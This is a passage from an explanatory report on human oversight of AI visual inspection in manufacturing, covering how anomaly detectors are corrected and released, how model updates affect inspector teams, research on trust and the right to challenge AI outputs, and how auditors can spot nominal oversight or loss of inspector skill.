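3. It flags the photograph if the score reaches a threshold, set so that about 90% of known good photographs score below it.
4. An engineer looks at one of the detector's errors and marks the photograph "normal" or "defect".
5. If the photograph is normal, the software adds its patches to the bank. A "novelty gate" can restrict this to patches that differ enough from everything already stored.
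6. If the photograph shows a defect that the detector missed, the software finds its most unusual patch and deletes the five stored patches closest to it.
7. The software rescores all the photographs, recalculates the threshold and moves on to the next error.

In symbols, the score of a photograph x is

s(x) = max over patches p of d(p),

where d(p) is the average distance from patch p to its nine nearest neighbours in the bank.

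Abbas and colleagues tested the method on MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 photographs that covers 15 kinds of product and material and 73 types of defect. For each kind, they split the test photographs at random 20 times. They used 70% for corrections and measured performance on the other 30%. These are some of the average AUC scores for detectors that started with a full memory bank:

| Product | Before | After, all patches added | After, with novelty gate |
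|---|---|---|---|
| Toothbrush | 0.826 | 0.972 | 0.927 |
| Metal nut | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| Pill | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.935 |
| Metal grid | 0.866 | 0.819 | 0.835 |

Without the gate, four products improved significantly and four got significantly worse. The gate kept out patches that added little, using as its cut-off the median distance between good patches in the review set and the original bank. It removed the harm for every product except grids, but also reduced the gain on toothbrushes.

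Detectors that started with only ten good photographs gained more, but the gains varied by product. On metal nuts, AUC rose from 0.677 to 0.927 after an average of 42 reviews, higher than the AUC of the uncorrected detector with a full bank. On capsules, it reached 0.699 after 80 reviews, compared with 0.940 for the full bank.

The method's most serious limit for inspection is that it learned almost nothing from missed defects. On toothbrushes, correcting only the false calls produced the whole improvement, while correcting only the missed defects left AUC unchanged in 13 of 20 splits and slightly lower on average. A second bank of known defect patches did worse, lowering AUC by 0.23 for pills and 0.30 for screws. Comparing patches also cannot reveal some defects, such as two swapped wires in a cable, because every patch still looks normal.

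With a fixed threshold, correcting false calls could also make the model pass defects it used to flag. An extra stored patch can shorten the distance between a photograph and its nearest neighbours but can't lengthen it. So until the bank reaches its size limit and the software starts discarding patches, each correction leaves every score the same or lower, including the scores of defective items. Recalculating the threshold may offset this. AUC can't show whether it does, because it measures how well the scores rank items, not how many defects fall below the threshold. The researchers' threshold also flags about a tenth of good items by design, which in the worked example would mean about 990 false calls instead of 495.

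Abbas and colleagues contrast a correction session of 13 to 20 minutes with the weeks or months that formal retraining takes in regulated manufacturing, but only the longer figure includes revalidation. An edited bank is a changed model, so a regulated factory would still have to test and approve it. The factory could edit a copy, test it and release it as a new static version. This would avoid retraining, but the corrections would no longer take effect immediately.

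### Why a corrected case can't prove that the correction worked

Running the 600 bubble photographs through the new version is not a reliable test, because it may have memorised them. Comparing it with the old version on the same photographs is also misleading. They became corrections because the old version got them all wrong, so it scores zero and almost any replacement looks like a great improvement.

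Section 6 of draft Annex 22 would rule out such evidence for critical uses in medicines manufacture. PIC/S calls for controls to keep test data from being used to develop, train or validate the model. A manufacturer can collect the test data after training or set them aside beforehand. Here it could train on 400 bubbles and keep 200 for the test. It should divide them by vial, not by photograph, because two pictures of one bubble are nearly the same example. PIC/S similarly says that the same physical object should not normally be used in both training and the final test.

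The manufacturer can use the 200 untouched bubbles to test whether the known fault is fixed. It also needs a test set that represents everything the camera captures, to check whether the model still finds cracks.

Test data also become less reliable with reuse, and PIC/S wants a record of which data a manufacturer tested with, when and how often. Suppose the supplier trains ten versions that each have a true detection rate of 90% and tests them all on the same 100 defective vials. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 71% chance that at least one version scores 94% or better. The supplier could release that version in good faith and report a score that is a few points too high by chance.

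Holding back test data is hardest for rare defects. If a factory has 12 examples of a rare crack and saves six for testing, only six are left for training. Even if the model detects all six test cracks, the evidence is weak, because that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 61%.

### A controlled release

The supplier first freezes the data by fixing the list of photographs and labels and storing a digest of it. The supplier then retrains the model and records the software and settings so that somebody else could repeat the training.

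The manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria before it sees any results. Under the draft annex, a process expert approves the criteria in advance, and the manufacturer has to document and investigate any failure to meet them. ENIQ recommends a blind trial, in which the developers know nothing about the test data. It says the trial can include flaws smaller than the system must find, to see how much margin the system has. It also says that flaw types with few training examples may count as worst cases.

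A test on untouched data may still not show which version is better. Suppose the old version catches 180 of 200 defective vials and the new one catches 184. The new version catches ten vials that the old one missed, but misses six that the old one caught. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time. The manufacturer should also look at those six vials. If all six have the same kind of crack, the new version may have a fault that doesn't show in the total.

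The next step is to test the new version on previously corrected cases, including those from earlier releases. Good results prove little, but a failure may mean that the new version has undone an earlier fix.

The manufacturer then runs both versions on the same live vials, but only the old version's output counts. Suppose the new version in the worked example removes 200 of the 495 false calls but adds 100 others. It also finds four of the ten missed defects and misses one that the old version caught. The two versions disagree on 305 items, which people can examine in about two and a half hours. Any difference in accuracy must come from those 305, so nobody needs to examine the other 9,695 to compare the versions. The comparison doesn't reveal defects that both versions miss.

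UKAS advises inspection bodies to assign responsibility for judging whether an AI system is fit for purpose and authorising its use. Before deciding whether to release a retrained model, the person responsible should see which errors it introduces as well as its total number of errors. They should be free to refuse release without losing a bonus tied to the launch date.

The manufacturer can limit the damage from a bad release by releasing the corrected model on one production line first. It also has to set the threshold again, because a score of 0.71 from the new version may not mean the same thing as 0.71 from the old one.

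After deployment, the manufacturer monitors the new version. ENIQ regards a rise in false calls as an early warning, since a model has far more opportunities to make false calls than misses. This warning works if unfamiliar images cause both false calls and misses. But a version trained on too many dismissed flags would pass items too readily, so false calls would fall while misses rose, and the factory might mistake the drop in false calls for an improvement. Testing with planted defects can expose this failure.

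To roll back to the old version, the manufacturer has to keep that version's model, threshold and software ready to run. It should also decide in advance what result will trigger a rollback, because people who have spent three months on a release tend to delay withdrawing it. Rolling back restores the bubble fault, and the manufacturer still has to decide what to do about vials that the new version has already passed. If the factory has since replaced the camera, the old version may no longer work properly.

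### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

Inspectors learn where a model tends to go wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, called an update compatible if it fits users' earlier experience of the model. A workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes an experiment in which people worked with an AI adviser for 150 rounds. After round 75, the researchers replaced the adviser, which was 80% accurate, with one that was 85% accurate. When the new adviser made errors in new places, the team did worse despite the adviser's higher accuracy. Compatible updates improved the team's results.

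The same thing could happen with the vial camera. Suppose inspectors correctly dismiss 90% of the false calls they are used to, such as bubbles, but only 10% of unfamiliar ones. The old version makes 495 familiar false calls, so the factory scraps about 50 sound vials. The new version makes 295 familiar false calls and 100 unfamiliar ones, so the factory scraps about 30 sound vials from the familiar calls and 90 from the unfamiliar ones, or 120 in all. The number of sound vials scrapped more than doubles, even though the model's accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

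A compatibility score might not give much warning of new errors. One simple score is the share of items the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 98.9%, which sounds reassuring only because the old version got so many easy items right.

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors during training. In simplified form, the quantity that training tries to minimise becomes

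ordinary error + λ × error on items the old version got right.

With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ preserves more of what the old version did well but can make the new version less accurate overall. A supplier that set λ too high might keep the model's behaviour familiar but leave the bubble fault uncorrected.

This research is now seven years old, and there seems to be little follow-up work. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes an attempt to improve the trade-off by tailoring updates to each user. In one comparison, the "users" were six groups such as husbands and wives. Eight variants of the method changed the result by −6.4% to +10.2% on average, with large differences between groups. There seems to be no recent experiment that follows people through an update, and none with professional inspectors. The 2019 result is therefore better evidence that the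 problem can occur than of how large it would be in a factory.

The disruption may also be temporary, as team performance in the 2019 experiment settled again after the update. An inspection body could shorten that period by showing inspectors the new false calls it collected while both versions ran side by side. Drapeau argues that a reviewer's qualification should apply to one person, one system, one version and one use, so a material update would require reassessing the reviewer.

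### What the rules say about changes

Draft Annex 22 has the strictest rule, which excludes continuously learning models from critical uses. For static models, its change control covers more than retraining. A factory that starts buying vials from another glassmaker, for example, must assess whether the model needs a new test and fully justify any decision not to run one. Similarly, the drug manufacturer in Bhandari's account now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data the tool wasn't trained on, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

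Change control is difficult if the manufacturer doesn't control the model. As Drapeau points out, a vendor that hosts a model can change the model, its instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule, perhaps without the manufacturer noticing. A manufacturer would need a contract that fixes the version or guarantees notice of changes.

The ban on continuous learning might not last. For the June workshop, EMA asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how manufacturers should validate them, and how safeguards could stay effective as a model changes through updates, retraining and drift. Asking these questions doesn't commit EMA to a change, and the event was mainly about generative AI. EMA could therefore permit language models and still exclude a vial camera that retrains itself.

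Clause 7.5.1 of ISO/IEC 17020:2026 requires accredited inspection bodies to validate changes, including modifications to off-the-shelf software, according to NATA. The clause doesn't mention continuous learning, but an inspection body would find it hard to comply using a model that changed after every shift. It might argue that it had validated the learning process as a whole, and an assessor would have to decide whether that was enough. *Transition requirements for inspections bodies to ISO/IEC 17020:2026* (2026), from Ireland's accreditation body, INAB, sets March 2029 as the final deadline for adopting the new edition.

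Section 5.1.6 of the UKAS bulletin is more flexible. It advises bodies to determine the impact of each change and to validate the system again if the change affects the original validation. For example, a new threshold would almost certainly affect the validation, but a new screen colour probably wouldn't.

The EU AI Act permits high-risk systems to keep learning, subject to two duties that do not apply yet. Under Article 15(4), developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. A model that ranks restaurants for inspection creates this kind of feedback loop if it learns only from the visits it recommends. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them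 in the technical documentation.

In nuclear inspection, ENIQ still relies on its 2021 guidance, which its *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) added to its table of recommended practices. ENIQ concluded that a model needs qualification no matter how inspectors use it, because even a backup reader may influence them. But EPRI does not require qualification for its reactor-head tool when it is used as a backup reader. An update to a backup reader might therefore need new qualification evidence at one plant and none at another. Practical experience is limited. ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* describes the first use of AI to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, at Sweden's Ringhals plant.

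### Changes approved in advance

When a manufacturer first asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a medical device, it can include a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts: a description of the intended modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. In the thesis *Application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Context of Visual Inspection* (2025), Gassenbauer considered these plans among practices that makers of injectable medicines could borrow from the device industry, and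 concluded that drug manufacturers still need clear strategies for change control.

A plan for the vial camera might allow retraining on verified images of bubbles and fibres, provided the camera, vials and defect types stay the same. It could require the retrained model to at least match the original detection rate for each defect type on a fresh test set, with no more than 5% false calls. A new camera or product would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

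Such a plan makes updates faster because people agree on the tests before anyone is under pressure to pass them. However, the firm that wants a change also judges whether the plan covers it, which gives the firm an incentive to interpret the plan too broadly. A badly written plan could also let performance decline slowly. If the detection rate may fall by one percentage point with each release, ten releases could take it from 90% to 80%. Comparing every release with the first approved version would prevent this.

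Draft Annex 22 and ISO/IEC 17020 have no equivalent procedure. A manufacturer or inspection body could still write an internal plan like this, as long as it documented and evaluated each change when making it.

### A known fault or an untested fix

Careful release testing takes time, and the faulty model stays in use until the corrected one is released. If four of the ten misses in each batch come from a known weakness in detecting cracks near the neck of the vial, that weakness would let through 240 defective vials during a 60-day release at one batch a day.

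Now suppose the supplier could install an untested fix today, with a 10% chance that it causes 20 additional misses per batch. If the factory noticed the damage after ten days, the expected cost would be

0.10 × 20 × 10 = 20 defective vials,

far fewer than 240. The two options would break even only if the damage went unnoticed for 120 days.

The safety argument for delaying an update depends heavily on how long a bad update would stay hidden. If a factory relied on inspectors' overrides to reveal the problem, it might not notice for months, because nobody disputes a pass. If it instead ran 100 planted defects past the camera every week, it would probably notice within days, since the updated model would catch about 70 of them instead of 90. Good monitoring weakens the argument against fast updates, at least where a missed defect is costly but not deadly.

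In continuous learning, each update adds to the risk of harm. If each daily update had a 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful update in 60 days would be about 45%.

Until the factory replaces the static model, inspectors could check the necks of passed vials by hand. If they caught 80% of the affected cracks, the number of defective vials getting through in 60 days would fall from 240 to 48. At five seconds per vial, though, the checks would take about 13 hours a day. The factory could also stop using the camera for the affected product, which may be the only defensible choice for an injectable medicine.

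Shortening the release process would often help more, and none of these rules sets a minimum duration for testing. If the factory had test vials, pass marks and approvers ready beforehand, it might cut the process from 60 days to ten, and the known weakness would then let through 40 defective vials. Frequent releases of frozen versions would provide much of the benefit of continuous learning and still leave a fixed version to test. The main constraint is the supply of unused defective samples, because each new test needs some and a good factory produces few.

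No field study seems to compare static and continuously learning models in inspection, so this case relies on calculations with invented rates. A factory with a slow release process and good monitoring could reach a different answer from one with a fast release process and poor monitoring. A static model also needs to be tested with planted defects, because drift can make it less accurate.

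## How the right to challenge changes trust

Inspection bodies let people challenge an AI partly to catch its errors and partly because they expect people to trust a system more if they can object to it. Some experiments support that expectation and others contradict it, partly because researchers have measured different things and called them all trust.

### Trust, reliance and justified reliance

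Stated trust is what people say about a system. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, for instance by asking people to rate from one to seven how much they agree that the system performs reliably. Reliance is how far people act on the system's outputs. Inspectors who accept a flag without checking it are relying on the AI, whatever they wrote on the questionnaire. Their reliance is justified if the AI performs well enough on that kind of output for the use they make of it.

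Stated trust, reliance and the share of reliance that is justified can each change without the others. Suppose a factory gives inspectors a button for disputing flags, and their average rating of the AI's reliability rises from four to five. They also look less closely, because they feel someone can fix errors later, and accept 100 of the 495 false calls in a batch instead of 50. Stated trust and reliance have both risen, but the model is no better, so less of the reliance is justified. In another factory, inspectors who spend all day redrawing the AI's boxes might rate it lower and still accept every pass, because they have no time to look at the passed items.

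How much an inspector should rely on a model also depends on which output it gives. In the worked example, 15% of flags and 99.9% of passes are correct, so an inspector who checks every flag and accepts most passes is being consistent. Asking inspectors only whether they trust "the AI" would not reveal why they treat flags and passes differently. Whether 99.9% is good enough depends on the harm a missed defect could cause.

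### People choose an AI they can adjust

The best-known evidence that control makes people more willing to use an algorithm comes from forecasting. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes. In the first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They learned that a statistical model was available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

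When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% when they could adjust each prediction by up to ten percentiles and 73% when they could overrule any ten of the 20 predictions.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could adjust the model. Of those who could not change it, 47% chose to use it, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust it by up to ten, five and two percentiles. The differences among those last three groups were not significant. The model was typically off by 17.5 percentiles, so an adjustment of two could not fix most of its mistakes, yet people were almost as willing to use the model with that limit as with the larger ones. If inspectors readily accept an AI after they gain a right to challenge it, their acceptance therefore doesn't show that the right is useful.

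The third experiment, with 818 people, gives a better idea of the effect on accuracy. After a first round of predictions, participants saw how far off they had been and chose a method for a second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to ten percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own predictions only | 24.5 |

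People picked these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But when Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the methods at random in the first round, people who adjusted the model freely also did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied than those who had to use its predictions unchanged, and more of them chose to use it without changes in the second round (30%, compared with 12%).

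A rough calculation from the errors in the table suggests that letting people adjust the model helps almost entirely because more of them then use it. If 32% of people use a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use a model they can adjust slightly, the average falls to 19.5. If everyone had to use the model unchanged, it would be 18.2. Inspectors often can't choose whether to use the AI, because the camera flags the vial regardless. Where the AI is compulsory, most of this benefit disappears, and what matters most is whether inspectors' overrides are accurate.

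A tight limit on adjustments would also be dangerous in inspection. If an AI measures a 12-millimetre crack as 4 millimetres and the inspector may change the figure by no more than 1 millimetre, the report can give a length of at most 5 millimetres. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledged that tight limits may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

Later experiments have confirmed the effect on people's willingness to use an algorithm. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that was off by about 80 bicycles on average. People were again more willing to use the model if they could adjust its predictions, in this case by up to 50 bicycles. About half the participants also saw charts of how the model worked,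 but these made no significant difference. Sixty-eight people predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions.

The right to adjust an algorithm's output can still make decisions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024) let people delegate a decision either to an algorithm or to an equally accurate human. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and this share rose by seven percentage points if they could monitor and adjust its recommendations. But they were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, so the right to adjust increased use of the algorithm and reduced the accuracy of the decisions. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), a summary of the study, says this trade-off probably depends on how reliable the algorithm is, how expert the person is, and whether the person can understand the algorithm's inputs. An inspector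 who can swirl a vial may therefore do better than the study's participants.

### Correcting an AI can lower people's opinion of it

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They showed 153 online workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes that an AI had supposedly drawn around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 photographs. One group deleted wrong boxes and added missing ones, and believed the system would learn from this between rounds. The other group only marked each result as right or wrong.

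The group that corrected boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. This happened whether the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%. People noticed when the system improved but did not trust it more. Correcting boxes had a modest effect, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in trust scores. Honeycutt and colleagues suggested that people remembered the errors better because they had spent time fixing them.

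The two groups differed both in what they did and in what they believed would happen to their answers. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested these two factors separately, using the same face task with 107 people and a constant accuracy of 80%. Believing that the system was learning had no significant effect. People who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse than people who only marked results did.

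Trust itself did not differ significantly in this experiment, although the paper's abstract describes a fall. The experiment was also not an independent replication, because two of its four groups reused data from 2020. The evidence that correcting an AI lowers trust therefore still depends heavily on one experiment.

For the same paper, 144 online workers and then 94 students reviewed a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It was right 80% of the time throughout. Some also edited its list of the five words that mattered most in each passage. Neither kind of feedback had a significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. Neither this program nor the system in the face experiment changed, but people in every group here thought the program became more accurate over time, while people in the face experiment thought the system became less accurate. So if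 inspectors report that a camera is getting worse, someone should test it with planted items before changing the model.

*No Explainability without Accountability*, by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, found that letting people give feedback to a model could raise trust. In two experiments with 180 people each, participants imagined sorting their boss's email into messages about hockey and messages about baseball. The model was 76.5% accurate in one experiment and 94.4% in the other. Some participants saw the three words that had most influenced each result. Some could correct the result, some could name three words that the model should use, and others could give no feedback.

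With the weaker model, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations did the opposite, mainly, it seems, because they showed how poor the model was. Naming words made people trust the model more but think it less accurate. A manager who asked users only about trust would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about this feature from one who asked only about accuracy.

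People who saw explanations but could not give feedback had the worst experience. However, Smith-Renner and colleagues did not find that explanations caused significantly more frustration without feedback than with it, so the data do not establish that seeing errors is frustrating because people can't fix them.

With the stronger model, neither feedback nor explanations had a clear overall effect on trust. But people who had to name three words without seeing the model's words trusted it less than people who neither named words nor saw an explanation. An inspector might react similarly if asked to annotate dozens of correct results.

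### What could explain the conflict

In 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues proposed that how correcting a system affects trust depends on the type of task. Redrawing a box around a face only fixes an obvious mistake, whereas choosing important words is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like teaching the system. Inspectors would then be prone to losing trust, because whether a speck in a vial is glass is a matter of fact. But the researchers did not vary subjectivity within a single experiment, and the text program also revealed more of its reasoning than the face detector did. The email results also count against this explanation, because correcting them raised trust even though whether a message is about hockey is about as objective as whether a photograph contains a face.

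Obvious errors don't explain the difference either. Feedback raised participants' trust even with the weaker email model, where they nearly always knew the right answer. That model got five of 20 messages wrong (25%), while the face detector made 18 errors in 90 (20%).

There is even less evidence that people gain trust because they see the system respond to their feedback. In the 2020 experiment, people trusted an improving system no more than a deteriorating one, and in the email experiments they gained trust without seeing any response. However, none of these studies let people watch a particular correction take effect. An inspector who corrects a bubble on Monday and sees the camera pass a similar one on Friday might react more strongly than someone who sees a general rise in accuracy.

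Another possibility is that people value control over the case in front of them more than the chance to improve a model. In the forecasting experiments, an adjustment immediately changed the person's own result and pay, much as an inspector's override releases a vial. In the face experiment, a correction was extra work that might help later. Such a preference could explain why an inspector would welcome an override button but resent drawing boxes for a supplier, though it doesn't explain the email results. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of control directly.

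None of these participants were professional inspectors, and a typical session lasted less than half an hour. Attitudes may change over months of use, especially if an update causes the model to make errors where inspectors don't expect them. An inspection body can test how a new right to challenge affects its own staff by measuring their stated trust, reliance and accuracy before and after introducing it. To measure reliance, it could plant wrong outputs and count how many the inspectors accept.

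### When a challenge mechanism misleads outsiders

Buyers, patients and most regulators never see inspectors at work. They may know only that a person reviews the AI's outputs or that complaints are possible. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) criticised governments for relying on human oversight to control the harms of algorithms. Oversight is nominal if a person has the formal power to intervene but lacks the time, skill, information or practical freedom to do so. An inspection body can truthfully tell a buyer that an inspector approves every result even when its oversight is nominal.

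If inspectors never override an AI, it may be making no mistakes, nobody may be checking its outputs, or inspectors may fear the consequences of overriding it. A simple calculation can often rule out the first explanation. Suppose tests have shown that 5% of a model's flags are wrong, and inspectors have reviewed 200 flags without overriding any. About ten of those flags would be expected to be wrong. If inspectors overrode every wrong flag, the chance of seeing no overrides would be less than one in 20,000. Even if they overrode only half of the wrong flags, the chance would be about 0.6%.

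An auditor can ask an inspector to override a flag on the spot, then follow the flagged vial. If nobody can retrieve it from the reject bin, the override changes only the record, and the vial stays rejected. The auditor should also ask for the list of people allowed to override the AI, the results of tests with planted errors, and the appraisals and bonuses of people who overrode it.

An auditor can most easily find reviews that are too fast by comparing the number of reviews with staff hours. The 585 flags in the worked example take nearly five hours to check. If the payroll shows one paid hour for that work, the inspectors had about six seconds per flag. Payroll records are useful because someone who adjusts the timestamps in the inspection log may not think to change the payroll. The auditor can also look for dozens of approvals entered within the same second. A fast review can still be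 a good one, so the auditor should then test how many planted errors inspectors catch at their normal pace.

An inspection body may present a low number of complaints as evidence that its AI is accurate. But an error leads to a complaint only if someone notices it, knows how to object and thinks it worth the trouble. Suppose the body wrongly rejects 100 sound welds in a year. Half the fabricators suspect an error, 40% of those know how to appeal, and one in ten of those considers an appeal worth the delay. The body receives

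100 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 2 appeals.

If a website redesign then hides the appeals page and the 40% falls to 20%, the number of appeals halves even though neither the welds nor the AI has improved. Missed defects would not appear in these figures. An auditor can request the results of random re-inspections and ask a sample of inspected parties, including those who did not complain, whether they knew they could. The auditor can also submit a test complaint to see whether anyone answers.

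Feedback that nobody reads is harder to detect, because people may believe it is having an effect. The experiments above happen to show this. Honeycutt's team never used the corrections, but told people that the system was learning and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds. In the 2026 face experiment, people who received this message slightly agreed, on average, that the system used their feedback correctly (4.7 out of 7).

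People may expect a model to learn even if nobody has told them it does. In the experiment with the weaker email model, 53% of those who had given no feedback expected the model to later get an email right that it had got wrong. Inspectors may wrongly expect the same of a static model. If they think it will learn from a bubble they dismissed, they may not report the fault to anyone who could fix it.

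Ignoring feedback also wastes useful information. After the email experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues tested how each person's feedback would have changed the weaker model's accuracy. Correcting 20 results would have raised it from 76.5% to 83.6% on average, and naming important words would have raised it to 86.2%. A mature inspection model would probably gain much less from 20 corrections.

Trust may also fall later. Honeycutt and colleagues cited earlier psychological research in which people trusted a decision-maker more if it considered their input, and less if it asked for their input and ignored it. An inspection body that collects corrections but ignores them may therefore gain some goodwill at first and lose it once inspectors find out.

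An auditor can check whether an inspection body assesses its inspectors' corrections to AI outputs by drawing ten at random from six months ago and asking what happened to each. The body should be able to name the person who assessed the correction, the decision and, if it accepted the correction for training, the model version that used it. A documented rejection is acceptable. If the body had assessed only half its corrections, the chance that all ten would have a decision on file is about one in 1,000. If it had assessed 90%, the chance would be 35%, so the sample detects widespread neglect but can miss occasional lapses.

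### Keeping the skill to disagree

All these rights depend on inspectors who can tell when the AI is wrong. An AI that does the first reading changes which items inspectors see, and so which skills they practise.

In the worked example, an inspector who reads the full batch without AI sees 100 defective items in 83 hours. An inspector who reads only the flags sees 90 in about five hours, which is much more concentrated practice, but never sees the ten that the AI misses. So inspectors may stay good at confirming defects that the AI has found but lose the ability to notice the ones it overlooks, which is the skill they need to dispute a pass.

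Inspectors who learned to inspect without AI may keep that skill for some time. Trainees who start with the AI may never acquire it, so the inspection body might not notice a problem until the older inspectors retire. No long-term study of inspectors seems to have measured either effect.

If the AI reads images better than people do, inspectors' loss of skill may hardly matter on a normal production day. But a factory may need people to inspect by hand when the camera fails, and a fair appeal needs a reviewer who can judge the image without the AI's output. Both situations are too rare to give inspectors much practice.

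Ford's recent experience is sometimes cited as evidence that companies lose essential skills when they automate. Ford says it hired 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", over three years to train younger staff and reprogram AI tools. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra said the company had relied increasingly on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Another executive, Charles Poon, said Ford had mistakenly thought AI and the company's existing design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product.

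Besides former employees, the 350 included specialists promoted from within Ford and recruits from other carmakers and suppliers, according to The Autopian, which drew on Automotive News. Much of their work is in design, where they look for possible failures before a part reaches the factory. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reported that Ford still uses an AI vision system in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras that check details such as hose and electrical connections and alert the operator to problems.

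Ford rose from tenth place to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality, and the company credits the veterans' work. But Ford changed other things over the same period, still recalls more vehicles than any other carmaker in America, and has an interest in telling a success story. Its account supports the view that experienced people are needed to build and correct AI tools, but doesn't show that inspectors who worked with AI had lost their skill.

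An inspection body can check how well its inspectors judge items without AI by regularly testing them on items of known condition. Spending 5% of an eight-hour shift on this would give each inspector 24 minutes, enough for 48 items at 30 seconds each. Ten of these could be defective, including kinds of defect that the AI tends to miss. After ten shifts, each inspector would have judged 100 defective items.

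Suppose an inspector working without the AI found 80 of 100 defects last year and 70 of a similarly difficult 100 this year. That drop could be due to chance. If five inspectors together went from 400 out of 500 to 350, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The inspection body could then increase the amount of unaided work, after ruling out other causes such as a worse screen or an unusually tired team. The unaided sessions also give inspectors back some of the practice they lose when they use the AI, as long as they learn afterwards which defects they missed.

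### Mechanisms, risks and checks

Each mechanism below can make an inspection more reliable or only make it look that way. The last column gives a check that would help an auditor tell which.

| Mechanism | Risk it reduces | Risk it introduces | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | A wrong output decides the case | Inspectors overrule correct outputs | Re-examine random samples of overridden and accepted outputs |
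| Limited adjustment | Staff avoid a useful tool | Large AI errors stay in the report | Plant outputs that are wrong by more than the limit |
| Human review of every flag | The factory scraps sound items | Hurried approval passes for oversight | Compare reviews with paid hours, and plant wrong flags |
| Explanation, such as a heatmap | Inspectors can't tell what the AI detected | A misplaced highlight discredits a correct flag | Plant correct flags with misplaced highlights |
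| Corrections used for retraining | The model repeats a known fault | Wrong labels enter training, or nobody reads the corrections | Trace random corrections to a decision and a model version, and verify a sample of the labels |
| Appeals and complaints | Wrong rejections stand | Silence passes for accuracy | Re-inspect at random, and ask inspected parties whether they knew they could object |
| Human backup for an AI first reading | Nobody can step in when the AI fails | The backup loses skill through lack of practice | Test inspectors regularly without AI |
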